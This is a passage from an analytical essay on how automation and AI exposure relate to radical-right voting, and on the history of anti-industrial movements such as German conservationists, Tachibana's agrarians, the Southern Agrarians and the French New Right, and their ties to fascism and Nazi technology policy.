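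Robots may not be the cause, since a region's decline could lead both its firms to automate and its voters to move right. To address this, Anelli and colleagues used the pace at which other countries adopted robots as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how many robots a region gets but has no other connection with how it votes. Caprettini and Voth had used clay soil in a similar way.

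An Italian region might have had many car workers before robots spread. If carmakers abroad suddenly buy a lot of robots, the robots have probably become better or cheaper, so Italian carmakers will probably buy them too. The region's politics can't have caused the purchases abroad. The researcher therefore predicts each region's robot adoption from its original mix of industries and the pace of adoption abroad, then checks whether regions with more predicted robots moved further right. In an invented example, if faster adoption abroad brings a region two more robots per thousand workers and raises the radical right's vote share by one percentage point, the estimate is half a point for each additional robot per thousand workers.

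The estimate is reliable only if foreign robots affect the region's voters solely through robots at home. That condition would fail if foreign carmakers used their robots to undercut the region's factories and take customers from them.

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), a later article by the same researchers, measures each person's exposure to robots. The measure combines the jobs that a person would probably have held in the labour market before robots, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. Using the older labour market makes sense because a man who lost his job in a car plant may now drive a van, and his current job would not show that robots had affected him. More exposed people tended to support the radical right more, even after the researchers controlled for nativism,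 cultural traditionalism, globalisation and the feeling of losing status.

Frey, Berger and Chen found a similar result for the United States in the 2016 presidential election. According to Knotz's summary in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (2025), places with more exposure to industrial robots gave more support to the populist right, in this case Donald Trump's Republicans.

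Robots account for only a small part of the radical right's rise. A Brookings overview attributes up to a third of the rise of extremism in Europe to economic uncertainty, and treats automation as a secondary part of that uncertainty. The researchers told PsyPost that they had documented one process behind a political change with many causes.

Machines can also push neighbours in opposite directions. Otteni and Weisskircher found that wind turbines in Germany were associated with more votes for both the Greens and the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a radical-right party. Turbines seem to divide people, but anyone who counted only the AfD's gains would conclude that they turn people to the right.

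### Status and blame

Many displaced workers choose the right, even though losing income ought to make them want more redistribution, which the left usually offers. One explanation, associated with the political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, is that people also care about subjective status, their own sense of where they stand in society. A machinist who becomes a warehouse supervisor may earn the same and still feel he has lost status because his skills no longer count. A party that promises to restore an older social order addresses that loss more directly than one that promises larger benefits.

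It also matters what workers blame for their insecurity. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) reports, in a review of earlier research, that they still blame trade and immigration and seldom blame automation. It also notes that Andrew Yang built his 2020 presidential campaign around jobs lost to technology and won over few voters.

The radical right can win the votes of people harmed by machines without mentioning machines, which is rather different from capturing an anti-technology movement, as some people fear it would. Germany's antisemites did talk about industry, though only to blame Jews for it.

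### Whether office workers follow factory workers

AI exposes a different group to automation. Graduates in office jobs gained from earlier waves and mostly voted for mainstream parties. If they now react as factory workers did, the radical right could gain many new supporters.

Knotz tested this with a survey in 27 countries in October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. About a third of both graduates and non-graduates thought that a robot, software or AI would probably replace them in their job within five years. Graduates who thought this had about 22% higher odds of supporting a populist right-wing party than other graduates, adding the two relevant terms of his model. That would raise a 10% chance of support to about 12%. Graduates are generally much less likely than other people to back these parties, and feeling replaceable closed roughly half of that gap.

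Surprisingly, the same feeling made no detectable difference among people without degrees, on whom most of the earlier research was based. The results may differ because Knotz measured fear, while the robot studies measured the use of machines. It is also unclear from his survey whether the fear moves people towards the populist right, since people drawn to it may simply be more pessimistic about their jobs.

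Studies that measure exposure by occupation disagree. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* compares the tasks in each occupation with the abilities described in AI patents, and uses survey data from 26 European countries. People in more exposed jobs supported the radical right more. Falling trust in politics and a tendency to blame migration for the effects of AI seemed to explain the link. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which combines observational and experimental data from Western Europe, found that exposed workers were less likely to support the left or the populist right and more likely to support the mainstream right, apparently because they expected AI to raise their pay.

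Findings may depend on what "exposure" means. An AI system that can draft contracts could replace a lawyer or let her take on twice as many clients, but a measure based only on her tasks would be the same in both cases. *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution* (2025) therefore separates exposure from complementarity, the extent to which AI makes a worker more useful. Workers with both were less likely to support right-wing populists. In *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction by asking British survey respondents about risks and opportunities separately.

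In the United States, AI was associated with more support for Democrats, at least in places where it was creating jobs. Antoniades and colleagues compared the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections county by county, using job advertisements to measure demand for AI workers. A rise of one standard deviation, or about 0.1% more AI vacancies, added 3.4 percentage points to the Democratic vote. The gain was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 in Democratic strongholds. The researchers attribute the gain partly to moderates rewarding the government for a stronger local economy and partly to the arrival of educated workers who already leaned left.

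But the Democrats held the presidency throughout the AI boom that the study covers, so it can't fully separate voters moving left from voters rewarding the party in office. The study also looks at hiring, so it can't show how people would react to mass redundancies. Antoniades and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that AI had not yet displaced workers on a large scale.

On this evidence, office workers as a group have not moved towards the radical right as factory workers did. Those who expect AI to help them behave like people who gained from earlier automation, while those who expect it to replace them show some of the same attraction to the radical right as factory workers. If AI begins to replace many people who now expect to gain from it, more office workers will feel that attraction, and the current averages will be a poor guide to their politics.

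### What parties offer people who fear AI

The radical right has so far offered little to these people. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find the 5,317 that dealt with AI and work, and checked its coding against human readers' coding. Among speeches with a clear view of AI, about nine in ten by radical-left members described it as a threat to workers. Radical-right, conservative and liberal members all presented AI as an opportunity in roughly 80 to 86% of such speeches, and as a threat in only about a third (a speech could do both).

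Chueri and Törnberg think the radical right sees AI through its existing concern with national strength and with falling behind other countries. Lubrano noticed a similar worry about China in some ecofascist documents. A party that wants its country to win a technological race has a reason not to campaign against the technology.

Few politicians of any kind talk about compensating people who lose out. Of the responses to AI and work that the speakers proposed, 55.2% concerned investment and adoption, 21.8% regulation or restriction, 20.6% training and 2.3% compensation. The position of people who lose out looks a little like that of the German masters, who had no party to represent them, though the radical left does offer restrictions.

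Voters do seem to want politicians to intervene on automation and AI. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention. The others read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician, and the pessimistic one raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points.

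Getting people to act was harder. Around 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% did. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by roughly 3 points. The statements also narrowed disagreement, because people who liked the technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement and people who disliked it reacted more to the optimistic one. AI may therefore be a poor issue for a party that wants to divide its supporters from everyone else, although participants read only three paragraphs from a fictitious politician, and a real campaign would last longer.

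### Votes, unions and welfare

The existing studies show only that a pool of possible recruits exists and that the radical right is drawing on it for its own purposes. Votes for a radical-right party do not show that it has captured a movement. Most of the voters in these studies had never belonged to an anti-technology group, so there was no group to lose its leaders or change its doctrine, and many probably had no particular opinion about robots. To detect capture by this route, researchers would have to follow members of an anti-technology movement over time and see which parties they joined.

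Unions might have drawn on distress over automation before the right did. In England they took up many of the machine-breakers' grievances, and Stanig told PsyPost that he and his colleagues suspect the decline of unions partly explains why this distress now benefits the right. A study of 15 Western European countries by Anelli and others makes this more plausible. It found that between 2002 and 2018, union membership fell in regions with more exposure to robots, mainly because jobs moved from unionised industries to less unionised ones. Robots may therefore create a grievance and also weaken the organisations best placed to take it up. This evidence doesn't prove that stronger unions would have kept these voters on the left.

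Welfare is the other obvious alternative. Colantone is fairly hopeful about it. Firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, he told Bocconi University, so in principle they produce the money for redistribution. But Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, cites earlier research in which benefits did not stop displaced workers from drifting towards populists. He suggests that this is because a job provides more than money. In his model, the payment that would fully make up for losing a job is

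T = M + (N₁ − N₀) / α

where M is the wage, N₁ is the value of the purpose, company and standing that a person gets from the job, N₀ is what the person would have of these without it, and α is how much the person values extra income. A benefit equal to the old wage covers only M. Anyone who gets more purpose or standing from work than from life outside it is still worse off.

Jacobs, who works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in the summer of 2026, with DeepMind's support. A fifth of workers would refuse to leave their jobs even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. But the typical worker who valued a job for its own sake would leave for 80% of their salary, and the typical worker who valued it mainly for status would leave for only 60%. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that money can't replace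 lost status. Jacobs points out, however, that over half of the workers who valued status would use the income to start a business or look for other work. Choosing to leave with a guaranteed income is also very different from being told that a machine will do your job.

His political results give some support to both explanations. People who worked mainly for pay were the most supportive of redistribution and of dismantling existing political institutions. But among those who expected AI to damage their industry, pessimism about politics rose most steeply in people who valued their work for its purpose, company or status. Benefits might satisfy many of the first group, but a party or union would probably also have to offer the second group some say over how employers use AI.

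## How criticism of industrial society entered fascist movements

The German master artisans blamed "Jewish capitalism" for their troubles but mostly wanted licences and guilds. Meanwhile, professors, architects and poets who had lost nothing to machines were developing a broader criticism of industrial society, and some of it entered fascist doctrine. This was not inevitable, though selectively arranged quotations can make it look that way. Criticism of technology becomes fascist only when someone adds a claim, unrelated to machines, about who belongs to the nation.

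### From the machine to the nation

The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines, cities and markets damage the way people live.
2. They also damage nature, above all the landscape we know.
3. That landscape made our people what they are, so harm to the land is harm to the people.
4. Outsiders brought the damage: foreigners, Jews or cosmopolitan financiers.
5. Restoring our people therefore means removing the outsiders or breaking their power.

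Many socialists would accept the complaints about what industrial society does to work and nature. Concern for nature becomes concern for a homeland when people claim that a landscape shapes a people. In the 1850s, the German folklorist Wilhelm Heinrich Riehl argued that the forests kept the German people vigorous. Someone can believe this and remain a harmless regionalist, because the belief doesn't determine who may live on the land.

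The claim about outsiders connects criticism of industrial society to fascism. No fact about looms or dams implies that claim, which depends on a separate belief that a people is a community of descent and that modern life is alien to it. Cheney's *Fascism and Conservation* recounts how, in the mid-1930s, Alwin Seifert, a garden architect with friends high in the Nazi Party, warned that reckless land reclamation would turn German landscapes into "Asiatic steppes", by which he meant barren land fit only for Slavs. Whether drainage dries out farmland is a question for soil scientists, and the answer does not depend on Seifert's view of Slavs.

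The same claim can also let fascists accept industrial technology. Gottfried Feder, an early Nazi economic theorist, divided capital into a "creative" kind, which funded German factories, and a "grasping" kind, which earned interest and which he associated with Jews. Anyone who accepted this division could hate modern capitalism and still admire heavy industry.

In *The Green and the Brown*, a history of conservation in Nazi Germany, Uekoetter thinks conservationists found it particularly hard to redirect their criticism at Jews. They had blamed industrialisation and urbanisation since the late nineteenth century, and he sees no way they could have shifted the blame to a small band of Jewish conspirators. His claim seems too strong as a point of logic, since the artisans had made a similar shift in blaming someone for the factories. But the difficulty helps to explain why so much conservation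 writing stayed free of antisemitism even when antisemitism was official policy.

### Germany before 1933

From the late nineteenth century, the life-reform movement promoted vegetarianism, natural healing, nudism and garden settlements as cures for city life. Its members could have little in common beyond their support for these cures. Richard Ungewitter, a nudist writer, wanted nudity to help Germans choose racially healthy partners. Adolf Koch, a socialist teacher, ran nudist schools for Berlin workers in the 1920s, and the Nazis later closed them.

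The homeland-protection movement was more conservative. Leh (2018), in *Kritische Betrachtung der Geschichte des Naturschutzes seit 1933*, dates its national league to 1904 and credits the founding to Ernst Rudorff, a composer who disliked what railways, tourism and modern farming were doing to the countryside. The league used peaceful methods, such as an unsuccessful petition against a hydroelectric dam at the Laufenburg rapids on the Rhine. Its first chairman, the architect Paul Schultze-Naumburg, wrote books comparing handsome old buildings with ugly new ones. He had disliked modern buildings for decades before he turned to racial theory. By 1928 he was explaining modern art by racial degeneration, and in 1930 he joined the Nazi Party.

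*Man and Earth*, a 1913 essay by the philosopher Ludwig Klages, was the most radical text of the period. It appeared in a volume for a gathering of youth groups on the Hoher Meissner, a mountain in Hesse. Klages listed the animals people were driving to extinction, the forests they were felling and the indigenous peoples "progress" was wiping out. He blamed capitalism and science, and behind them Christianity, which he thought had taught people to despise the living world. He later expanded this into a theory that the calculating intellect is the enemy of the soul.

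Klages was an antisemite, and in other writings he blamed Judaism for much of what *Man and Earth* blames on Christianity. Some Nazis admired him, but Alfred Rosenberg, the party's chief ideologue, attacked him publicly in 1938. A publisher reissued *Man and Earth* in 1980, as the German Greens were forming, for readers who mostly rejected his other opinions. The essay's argument doesn't depend on his antisemitism, which is a good reason to treat the two separately.

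The youth movement divided over the same question. Its best-known part, the Wandervogel ("wandering bird"), started in a Berlin suburb in 1901 and took middle-class teenagers out of the city to hike, sing and sleep in barns. After a Wandervogel group in Zittau turned away a Jewish girl in 1913, the leadership let local groups decide whom to admit.

The movement split openly after the First World War. Alfred Kurella went from the hikers to the Communist Party and later became a cultural official in East Germany. On the right, the Artaman League sent young people to work on eastern estates from 1924, partly to replace Polish seasonal labourers. Heinrich Himmler, later head of the SS, was a member. The league took its inspiration from Willibald Hentschel, who, according to François's *Le blé noir*, believed that only healthy living away from cities, together with eugenics, could stop Germany's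 degeneration. In the same years, young Zionists were training on German farms for life on a kibbutz. All of these people thought the city was bad for the young and farm work was good for them, but only the Artamans concluded that Poles had to leave.

Gustav Landauer, a Jewish anarchist writer, shows even more clearly that criticism of industrial society could be separate from far-right politics. He wanted Germans to abandon industrial capitalism for rural communes, and he wrote warmly about the *Volk* (the people), a word the racist right was claiming. Right-wing troops murdered him in Munich in 1919.

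### Conservationists in the Nazi Party

If the ideas of homeland protection led naturally to Nazism, conservationists should have joined the party in unusual numbers. Leh gives figures for 31 conservation commissioners, the unpaid local and regional officials who did most of the everyday work:

| | Local commissioners | Regional commissioners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never joined the party | 5 | 1 | 6 |
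| Joined in 1933 or earlier | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Joined in 1937 or later | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 23 | 8 | 31 |

The proportion of 25 out of 31 is less damning than it looks, because these men held posts under a Nazi state, which was unlikely to favour its opponents, and many commissioners were teachers, whom the party pressed to join anyway. The gap between 1933 and 1937 is also less significant than it seems, because the party closed its rolls to most newcomers in May 1933. It would help to know how many of the twelve early members joined before Hitler became chancellor, when membership still had disadvantages, but the table groups them with everyone who joined during 1933.

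Cheney finds that leading preservationists took part in the Nazi Party at about the same rate as other professional groups until 1939, and apparently at a higher rate afterwards. Peter Staudenmaier, a historian of the German far right, used a different figure in a 1995 essay on the party's "green wing": 60% of the members of several 1920s conservation groups had joined by 1939, compared with about 25% of teachers and lawyers. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they count different people. Membership rates also don't show why people joined.

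The dispute is mainly about why conservationists supported the Nazis. Staudenmaier stresses the ideas the two groups shared, such as rootedness in the soil. Uekoetter thinks the conservationists were mainly opportunists who wanted a national conservation law and didn't much care who passed it. His *Green Nazis?* (2007) dates their great enthusiasm for the regime to the conservation law of 1935, after two years of setbacks, and that timing fits opportunism better than conviction.

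Closmann (2007), in *Review of Frank Uekoetter's The Green and the Brown*, finds this mostly persuasive, but notes that some leading conservationists praised the law as an expression of Nazi ideology. He thinks other scholars might not accept that right-wing tendencies in the movement were weak. Scholars also disagree about what to learn from this history. Religion & Liberty Online's *How Green Were the Nazis?* describes an essay collection of the same name whose editors concluded that environmentalism has never been "inherently benign". The historian John Alexander Williams replied that this conclusion "rings hollow" given the evidence in the essays.

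The career of one commissioner, Wilhelm Lienenkämper, shows how hard it is to infer motives from quotations. According to Leh, in October 1933 he gave a "Sieg Heil" for the two men who had "called off" world citizenship, probably Hindenburg and Hitler. Uekoetter recounts that in 1938 he published an essay calling the conservation law a direct expression of the Nazi worldview and demanding "totality and sacrifice" on nature's behalf. He may have been a believer, or he may have been a frustrated official using the only language that might get his superiors' attention, since the essay complains at length that nobody was enforcing the law. By 1942 he was writing that a 1911 satire on the feebleness of conservation still applied.

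The 1933 speech suggests more than a bargain over legislation, because the law was still nearly two years away. But Uekoetter points out that most of what conservationists published under the Nazis could be republished today "without raising eyebrows", so a collection of the ugliest passages will mislead readers about the rest.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Staudenmaier himself holds that ecology prescribes no politics until somebody interprets it through a theory of society. Cheney's account suggests that in this case the theory was nationalism. Many preservationists wanted to restore national greatness and blamed parliamentary democracy, Marxism and selfish individualism for Germany's decline, while only some approved of the racism. Their nationalism brought them close to the regime, and much of their remaining reason for supporting it was the hope of a preservation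 law. For anyone worried about capture, this opportunism is at least as troubling as the ideology, because a movement can serve the far right without first adopting its beliefs.

### Tachibana's farmers and Tokyo's electricity

German conservationists petitioned and filled in forms. For an anti-industrial group that took up violence alongside the far right, Japan offers a better case.

Tachibana Kozaburo left an elite Tokyo school in 1915 and went back to farm near Mito, north-east of the capital. He had been reading Tolstoy and the English socialist Edward Carpenter. The "brotherhood village" he built with his family was much like the Tolstoyan communes then appearing in other countries, and was in no way fascist. He belonged to a broad current of thought called *nohonshugi*, the belief that agriculture is the foundation of the nation, which also included landlords and officials who had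 no wish to overturn anything.

Around 1930, the price of silk, which many farming families relied on for cash, collapsed in the world depression, and rice prices fell too. Around the same time, Tachibana met a circle of young naval officers who were planning to overthrow the government. In 1931 he opened a school that taught farming and patriotism to village youths, and he recruited some of its pupils.

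His writings from this period contain nearly every step of the argument set out above. He held that cities and capitalism were ruining the villages, and that the villages were the real Japan, a community of farmers united under the emperor. He wrote that Tokyo looked to him like a branch shop of London, which turned a complaint about the treatment of farmers into one about foreign contamination. Farmers had good reason to resent Tokyo's banks and politicians, but these were Japanese, so he could blame foreigners only by portraying the city as foreign.

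On 15 May 1932 the officers and a group of army cadets killed the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and attacked other targets in Tokyo, including the police headquarters and a bank. Tachibana's followers, who called themselves the Peasants' Death-Defying Squad, attacked six electrical substations to black out the city, but they did little damage and the power stayed on.

The sabotage of the grid served the officers' plan, although it looks like a pure attack on technology. The officers hoped that disorder would bring martial law and then a military government, and a blackout would have helped. The farmers apparently hoped for a country of self-governing villages. Instead, the uprising ended government by political parties until after the Second World War, and the military men who gained from this built up heavy industry as fast as they could. A court sentenced Tachibana to life imprisonment,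 though he was free by 1940, while the longest sentence for a naval officer was fifteen years.

The capture was limited, because Tachibana kept control of his school and wrote his own doctrine. But he lent his followers to people with different aims, and those people's allies won. The political theorist Maruyama Masao regarded agrarianism as a distinctive feature of Japanese fascism, yet it had no influence over industrial policy. The Tolstoyan village had existed for about fifteen years without producing a plot. Shared enemies, a rural crisis and personal acquaintance were then enough to bring the two groups together.

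### The Southern Agrarians and Seward Collins

In 1930 twelve writers from the American South, most of them connected with Vanderbilt University in Nashville, published *I'll Take My Stand*. Their opening statement set an "agrarian" way of life against an "industrial" one. They argued that industry made work hurried and joyless, then sold people goods to make up for it, and that it also weakened religion, manners and the arts. They did not propose sabotage and offered hardly any policy.

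The Southern Agrarians' argument against industry quickly became a defence of a homeland, because the good society they described was the old South. Most of the contributors to *I'll Take My Stand* took white supremacy for granted. The historian Frank Owsley wrote about freed slaves with open contempt, and Robert Penn Warren, later a famous novelist and poet, contributed a defence of segregation. The case against factories did not require these racial views, which came from the contributors' idea of whose South they were defending.

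The Agrarians needed somewhere to publish, and Seward Collins, a rich New York editor, gave them space in the *American Review*, which he founded in 1933. Collins wanted to bring together several groups that disliked modern capitalism, among them the English distributists, who wanted small property spread widely. He also praised Mussolini in the magazine's first months, but the Agrarians still contributed regularly. Some of them disagreed with him in private, but he was one of the few editors who would print long essays against industrialism.

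In 1936 Grace Lumpkin, a left-wing novelist, interviewed Collins for an anti-fascist magazine. He told her that he was a fascist, admired Hitler and Mussolini, and wanted a king. Lumpkin linked the Agrarians to these views, and Allen Tate, one of their leading members, had to reply in *The New Republic*. He wrote that he was so opposed to fascism that he would choose communism if it were the only alternative, even though he had wanted to call the group's 1930 book *Tracts Against Communism*. Several of the group moved to other outlets, and the *American Review* closed in 1937.

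Judged by the signs of capture, Collins did not capture the Agrarians, but their alliance with him damaged their reputation. He controlled the magazine but not the Agrarians, and he didn't get them to write fascist doctrine. The critics still had a fair point, because the Agrarians had known for three years whose magazine it was.

The contributors' later careers are more revealing than the scandal. Donald Davidson and Warren had signed the same manifesto against industry, but nobody could have predicted from it how either man's views on race would develop. Davidson kept his racial views and led a segregationist organisation in Tennessee in the 1950s, while Warren publicly gave up his defence of segregation and wrote sympathetically about the civil rights movement.

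### The French New Right changes its mind

In Germany, Japan and the South, critics of industry either already held nationalist ideas or acquired them. The French New Right, by contrast, began with ethnic politics and a high opinion of technology, and turned against technology later.

The New Right formed around GRECE, a group of intellectuals founded in 1968 whose leading figure is Alain de Benoist. François identifies one of its fellow travellers, Robert Dun, a French former member of the SS, as a forerunner who was already publishing a radical right-wing ecology in the early 1970s. De Benoist was unimpressed by ecology at the time. He and his colleagues celebrated what they called the Promethean character of European civilisation, its drive to master nature. In 1977, writing under a pseudonym, he mocked ecologists for wanting to return to nature while refusing to accept selection, inequality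 and hierarchy as natural facts.

*En vert et contre tous* (François, 2022) traces GRECE's reversal on technology. In the early 1980s the group took up Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who thought modern technology reduces the world to a stock of resources. De Benoist published a long article on Heidegger and technology in 1985 and announced the end of the ideology of progress in 1994. GRECE condemned "technological Prometheanism" in its 2000 manifesto. By 2007 de Benoist had written a book in favour of degrowth, the deliberate shrinking of production and consumption.

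His views on ethnicity had changed much less. In the second half of the 1970s the New Right had replaced open talk of racial superiority with a "right to difference", the idea that every people should keep its identity by not mixing with others. Ecology suited this idea well, because it let the New Right argue that a people needs its habitat just as a species does, and that immigration is therefore a kind of environmental damage. François calls the result an "ecology of populations". Terre et Peuple, a more openly racial offshoot, produced a sticker that gives the declining white share of world population and calls for preserving "(bio)diversity".

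The same people held opposite views of technology twenty years apart and were on the far right both times, so hostility to technology can't have put them there.

François also identifies where the New Right departs from Heidegger, its philosophical source. A follower of Heidegger can say that technology has escaped human control. New Right writers also blame the Enlightenment, globalisation and flows of people. Because they blame migration too, a reader can start by opposing data centres and end up supporting deportation.

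François thinks these New Right writers are sincere about ecology, but he also describes their quoting of left-wing authors as a strategy that let them drop embarrassing references to Nazism and start conversations with the left. The degrowth economist Serge Latouche agreed to talk with them, but the sociologist Alain Caillé refused because he did not want to be used. The New Right picked up vocabulary from the left this way, but François's evidence concerns changes in far-right thought and shows much less about where the left's own followers went.

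The electoral far right has mostly avoided criticizing industrial society. François reports that Jean-Marie Le Pen still dismissed ecology in 2010 as a pastime for well-off bohemians. Gaudier (2025), in *Ecofascismes*, finds that most far-right parties remain friendly to fossil fuels and economic growth, although they borrow the idea that natives are the natural guardians of their land. She explains that parties, unlike intellectuals, have to please voters. A party that wants votes from car owners will adopt the ideas about immigrants without asking those voters to give things up.

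### Morris, Gandhi and Ellul

*Nature and Nationalism* (1997), a dissertation on Germany's New Right, argues that there are several environmentalisms, just as there are several nationalisms. Hostility to industry also takes several forms, and some of industry's most thorough critics never associated with the far right.

William Morris, the English designer and poet, was as nostalgic as anyone in this section. He loved the Middle Ages, hated what factories did to craftsmen and set his novel *News from Nowhere* (1890) in a future England that had returned to handwork and clean rivers. Seward Collins admired medieval guilds too. But Morris was a revolutionary socialist who blamed the owners of the machines, and he was happy to let better machines do irksome work. Anybody could join his future England, because a society can abolish class, though it can't abolish ancestry.

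Mohandas Gandhi had more reason than German critics of industry to see it as alien. A foreign power ruled India, and machine-made cloth from Lancashire had ruined many of its weavers. In *Hind Swaraj* (1909) he called machinery the chief symbol of modern civilisation and "a great sin", and he located the true India in its villages. He tied his criticism of industry to a homeland, but he refused to turn it against a people. He blamed modern civilisation for the damage and thought the English were suffering from it too, and he told Hindus who wanted India for Hindus alone that they were living in a dream. In 1948 a Hindu nationalist murdered him for being, in the killer's view, too generous to Muslims.

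Jacques Ellul, a French Protestant thinker, argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that "technique", the search for the most efficient method in every field, had become a force that nobody controls and that capitalists and communists serve equally. The Vichy regime had dismissed him from his university post in 1940, and he spent the rest of the war helping the Resistance and people in hiding. His theory is bleaker than Klages's but in one respect safer, because it blames no group. Readers who want a group to blame have to add one themselves, as the New Right did with Heidegger.

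Morris blamed a class for the harms of industrial society, Gandhi blamed a civilisation, and Ellul blamed a process. A critic who doesn't say who or what is responsible leaves others to supply the answer. This matters for campaigns against AI, where it is often hard to tell who made a decision. But ideas alone probably don't explain why Tachibana's politics turned out differently. Morris had a socialist movement around him and Gandhi led a mass campaign with its own discipline, whereas Tachibana had a farm school and some friends in the navy.

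### Does anti-AI nostalgia sound fascist?

Goedecke, a software engineer and blogger, sees similarities to fascist rhetoric in how some programmers now write about AI. He begins his 2026 essay with a parody of this writing. In the parody, programmers lived for their craft until money and language models gave the industry over to a "degenerate spirit", and real programmers must now drive out the parasites responsible. He then compares it with passages from Hitler; from the Italian far-right philosopher Julius Evola, who complained about a "reign of quantity"; and from Ezra Pound, the American poet and supporter of Mussolini, who wrote that usury rusts the craftsman's chisel. He also cites the novelist Umberto Eco, who listed the cult of tradition and the rejection of modernism first among fascism's features.

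The parody is good, but it is weak evidence because Goedecke chose the words "degenerate" and "parasites" himself. He links to real posts that he says have elements of this attitude, and he likes some of them. Apart from the words he chose, the resemblance is mostly nostalgia for skilled work, which would implicate Morris as much as any programmer. Pound's lines about the chisel could almost be Morris's, but his wartime broadcasts from Rome, in which he blamed Jews for usury, made him a fascist propagandist.

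The comparison with fascism can also be made against supporters of technology. Goedecke observes that other people call language models an inherently fascist tool, and that fascism has had a strong pro-technology current of its own. If supporting technology and opposing it both count as signs of fascism, neither is much use for identifying it. Uekoetter repeats a better answer from the Israeli novelist Ephraim Kishon, who heard that the Nazis had shared his dislike of some modern art. Kishon said he wouldn't take up smoking just because Hitler had hated cigarettes.

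Goedecke more or less agrees. He admits that he comes close to making "the worst argument in the world", which condemns a thing by putting it in a category with a bad name. He says that pointing out an argument's structural similarity to fascist ones doesn't refute it, and is no more devastating than pointing out the same similarity in *The Lord of the Rings*, which Italian neo-fascists adore. He adds that it is sometimes good to try to halt the march of progress, and says only that the similarity bothers him.

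His more serious worry, which doesn't depend on the resemblance, is that some engineers may come to see AI companies as an enemy against whom everything is permitted. He asks what tactics they would then rule out and what positions they might eventually accept. Militant tactics can come from any political direction, so the question about positions bears more closely on capture by the far right. The German conservationists are a better guide to that question than Evola. Closmann recounts how campaigners stopped mining on the Hohenstoffeln, a mountain in Baden, by going privately to Himmler. Hans Klose, who later headed the national conservation agency and was not a dedicated Nazi, still thought after the war that this had been "a very clever move".

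## What authoritarian governments did with technology once in power

German conservationists may have saved one mountain by appealing to Himmler, but their larger bargain with the Nazi regime turned out badly. They got a conservation law, and the party's agrarians got a ministry. The regime still spent the 1930s building motorways and an air force, and it overrode both groups when they got in the way.

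### The nature-protection law

Hermann Göring personally pushed through Germany's Law for the Protection of Nature, which passed on 26 June 1935. It let officials protect rare species, natural monuments such as old trees and waterfalls, and whole reserves. Clare writes in *Nazi Environmentalism* that Article 20 required consultation with conservation officials about any project that might alter the open landscape.

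Section 6, however, exempted most of what a conservationist might want to stop. In German History in Documents and Images' translation, *Law for the Protection of Nature (1935)*, protection was not to impair the use of areas that mainly served the military, important public roads, shipping or "vital economic enterprises".

The law wasn't especially Nazi either, since its main provisions came from a bill that the democratic parliament had debated in 1927 and failed to pass (Chapoutot 2012, *The Nazis and Nature*). The law also created no paid enforcement post.

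In 1936 the Nazi regime adopted a Four Year Plan to make Germany self-sufficient and ready for a long war. Göring, who also ran the forests, took charge of it. He had praised sustainable forestry, but forestry quotas now rose steeply, and the planners wanted to cultivate two million more hectares. A decree of April 1935 had protected a fragile strip of dunes on the island of Rügen. A year later, as Chapoutot recounts, the regime's leisure organisation began building a resort there for 20,000 holidaymakers, and its builders mixed the protected sand and gravel into the concrete.

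The conservationists gained something lasting, since the law stayed in force in West Germany until 1976. But it did little to restrain the government that passed it.

### Darré's farmers

Richard Walther Darré, who became agriculture minister in 1933, wanted to make farmers the new nobility of a more agrarian Germany, under the slogan "blood and soil". *The NSDAP and Agriculture in Germany 1928-1938* (Farquharson, 1972) finds that the Nazis took little interest in the land before 1928 and that their rural campaign from 1930 was mainly opportunism, though their belief in the peasantry as the nation's "life-source" was apparently sincere.

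Darré's early achievement was the Hereditary Farm Law of September 1933, which kept certain farms in one family by forbidding the owner to divide, sell or mortgage them. Fixed prices also protected farmers from the market. They helped farmers until about 1936, but then stopped them from profiting as the rest of the country grew richer.

Farm workers left anyway, and their number fell from 1.8 million in 1933 to 1.4 million in 1939, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Richard Walther Darré, Reich Farm Leader and Reich Minister of Food*. The state took farmland for roads, airports and bases, and 5,600 farms for the fortifications on the western border alone. Decrees forbade leaving the land, but Farquharson finds that nobody seems to have cared about them. Darré lost his duties in 1942.

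Darré was never a consistent opponent of technology. He promoted chemical fertilisers to raise yields, and he reacted furiously to articles warning, as Seifert had, that Germany was turning into steppe. Chapoutot argues that in "blood and soil" the blood always came first, and Darré's record supports this, since the racial part of his programme fared much better than the agrarian part. He failed to bring back an agrarian Germany. In 1949 a court sentenced him to seven years in prison on charges that included expropriating Jewish and Polish farmers and refusing food to German Jews.

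### Motorways, bombers and rockets

The Nazi regime authorised a national motorway network in June 1933. In *The Third Reich in Power*, Evans traces the idea to Italy, which had built a prototype by 1924, and to a private German scheme that collapsed in the Depression. Fritz Todt, the engineer in charge, presented the roads as works of art that followed the land, and Seifert advised him on the landscaping. Conservationists could therefore influence how a motorway looked but had little say in whether it was built.

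Rearmament was far more important to Hitler. In February 1933 he told his ministers that the next five years must be devoted to it and that every public job scheme must be judged by whether it helped. The regime hid much of the cost in bills that never appeared in its budget, so estimates differ. Moorhouse, in *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament*, puts arms spending at 1% of GDP in 1933 and 20% in 1938. A table in the student journal *Populo Spring 2019* gives 3% and 17% of national product for the same years, and 23% for 1939.

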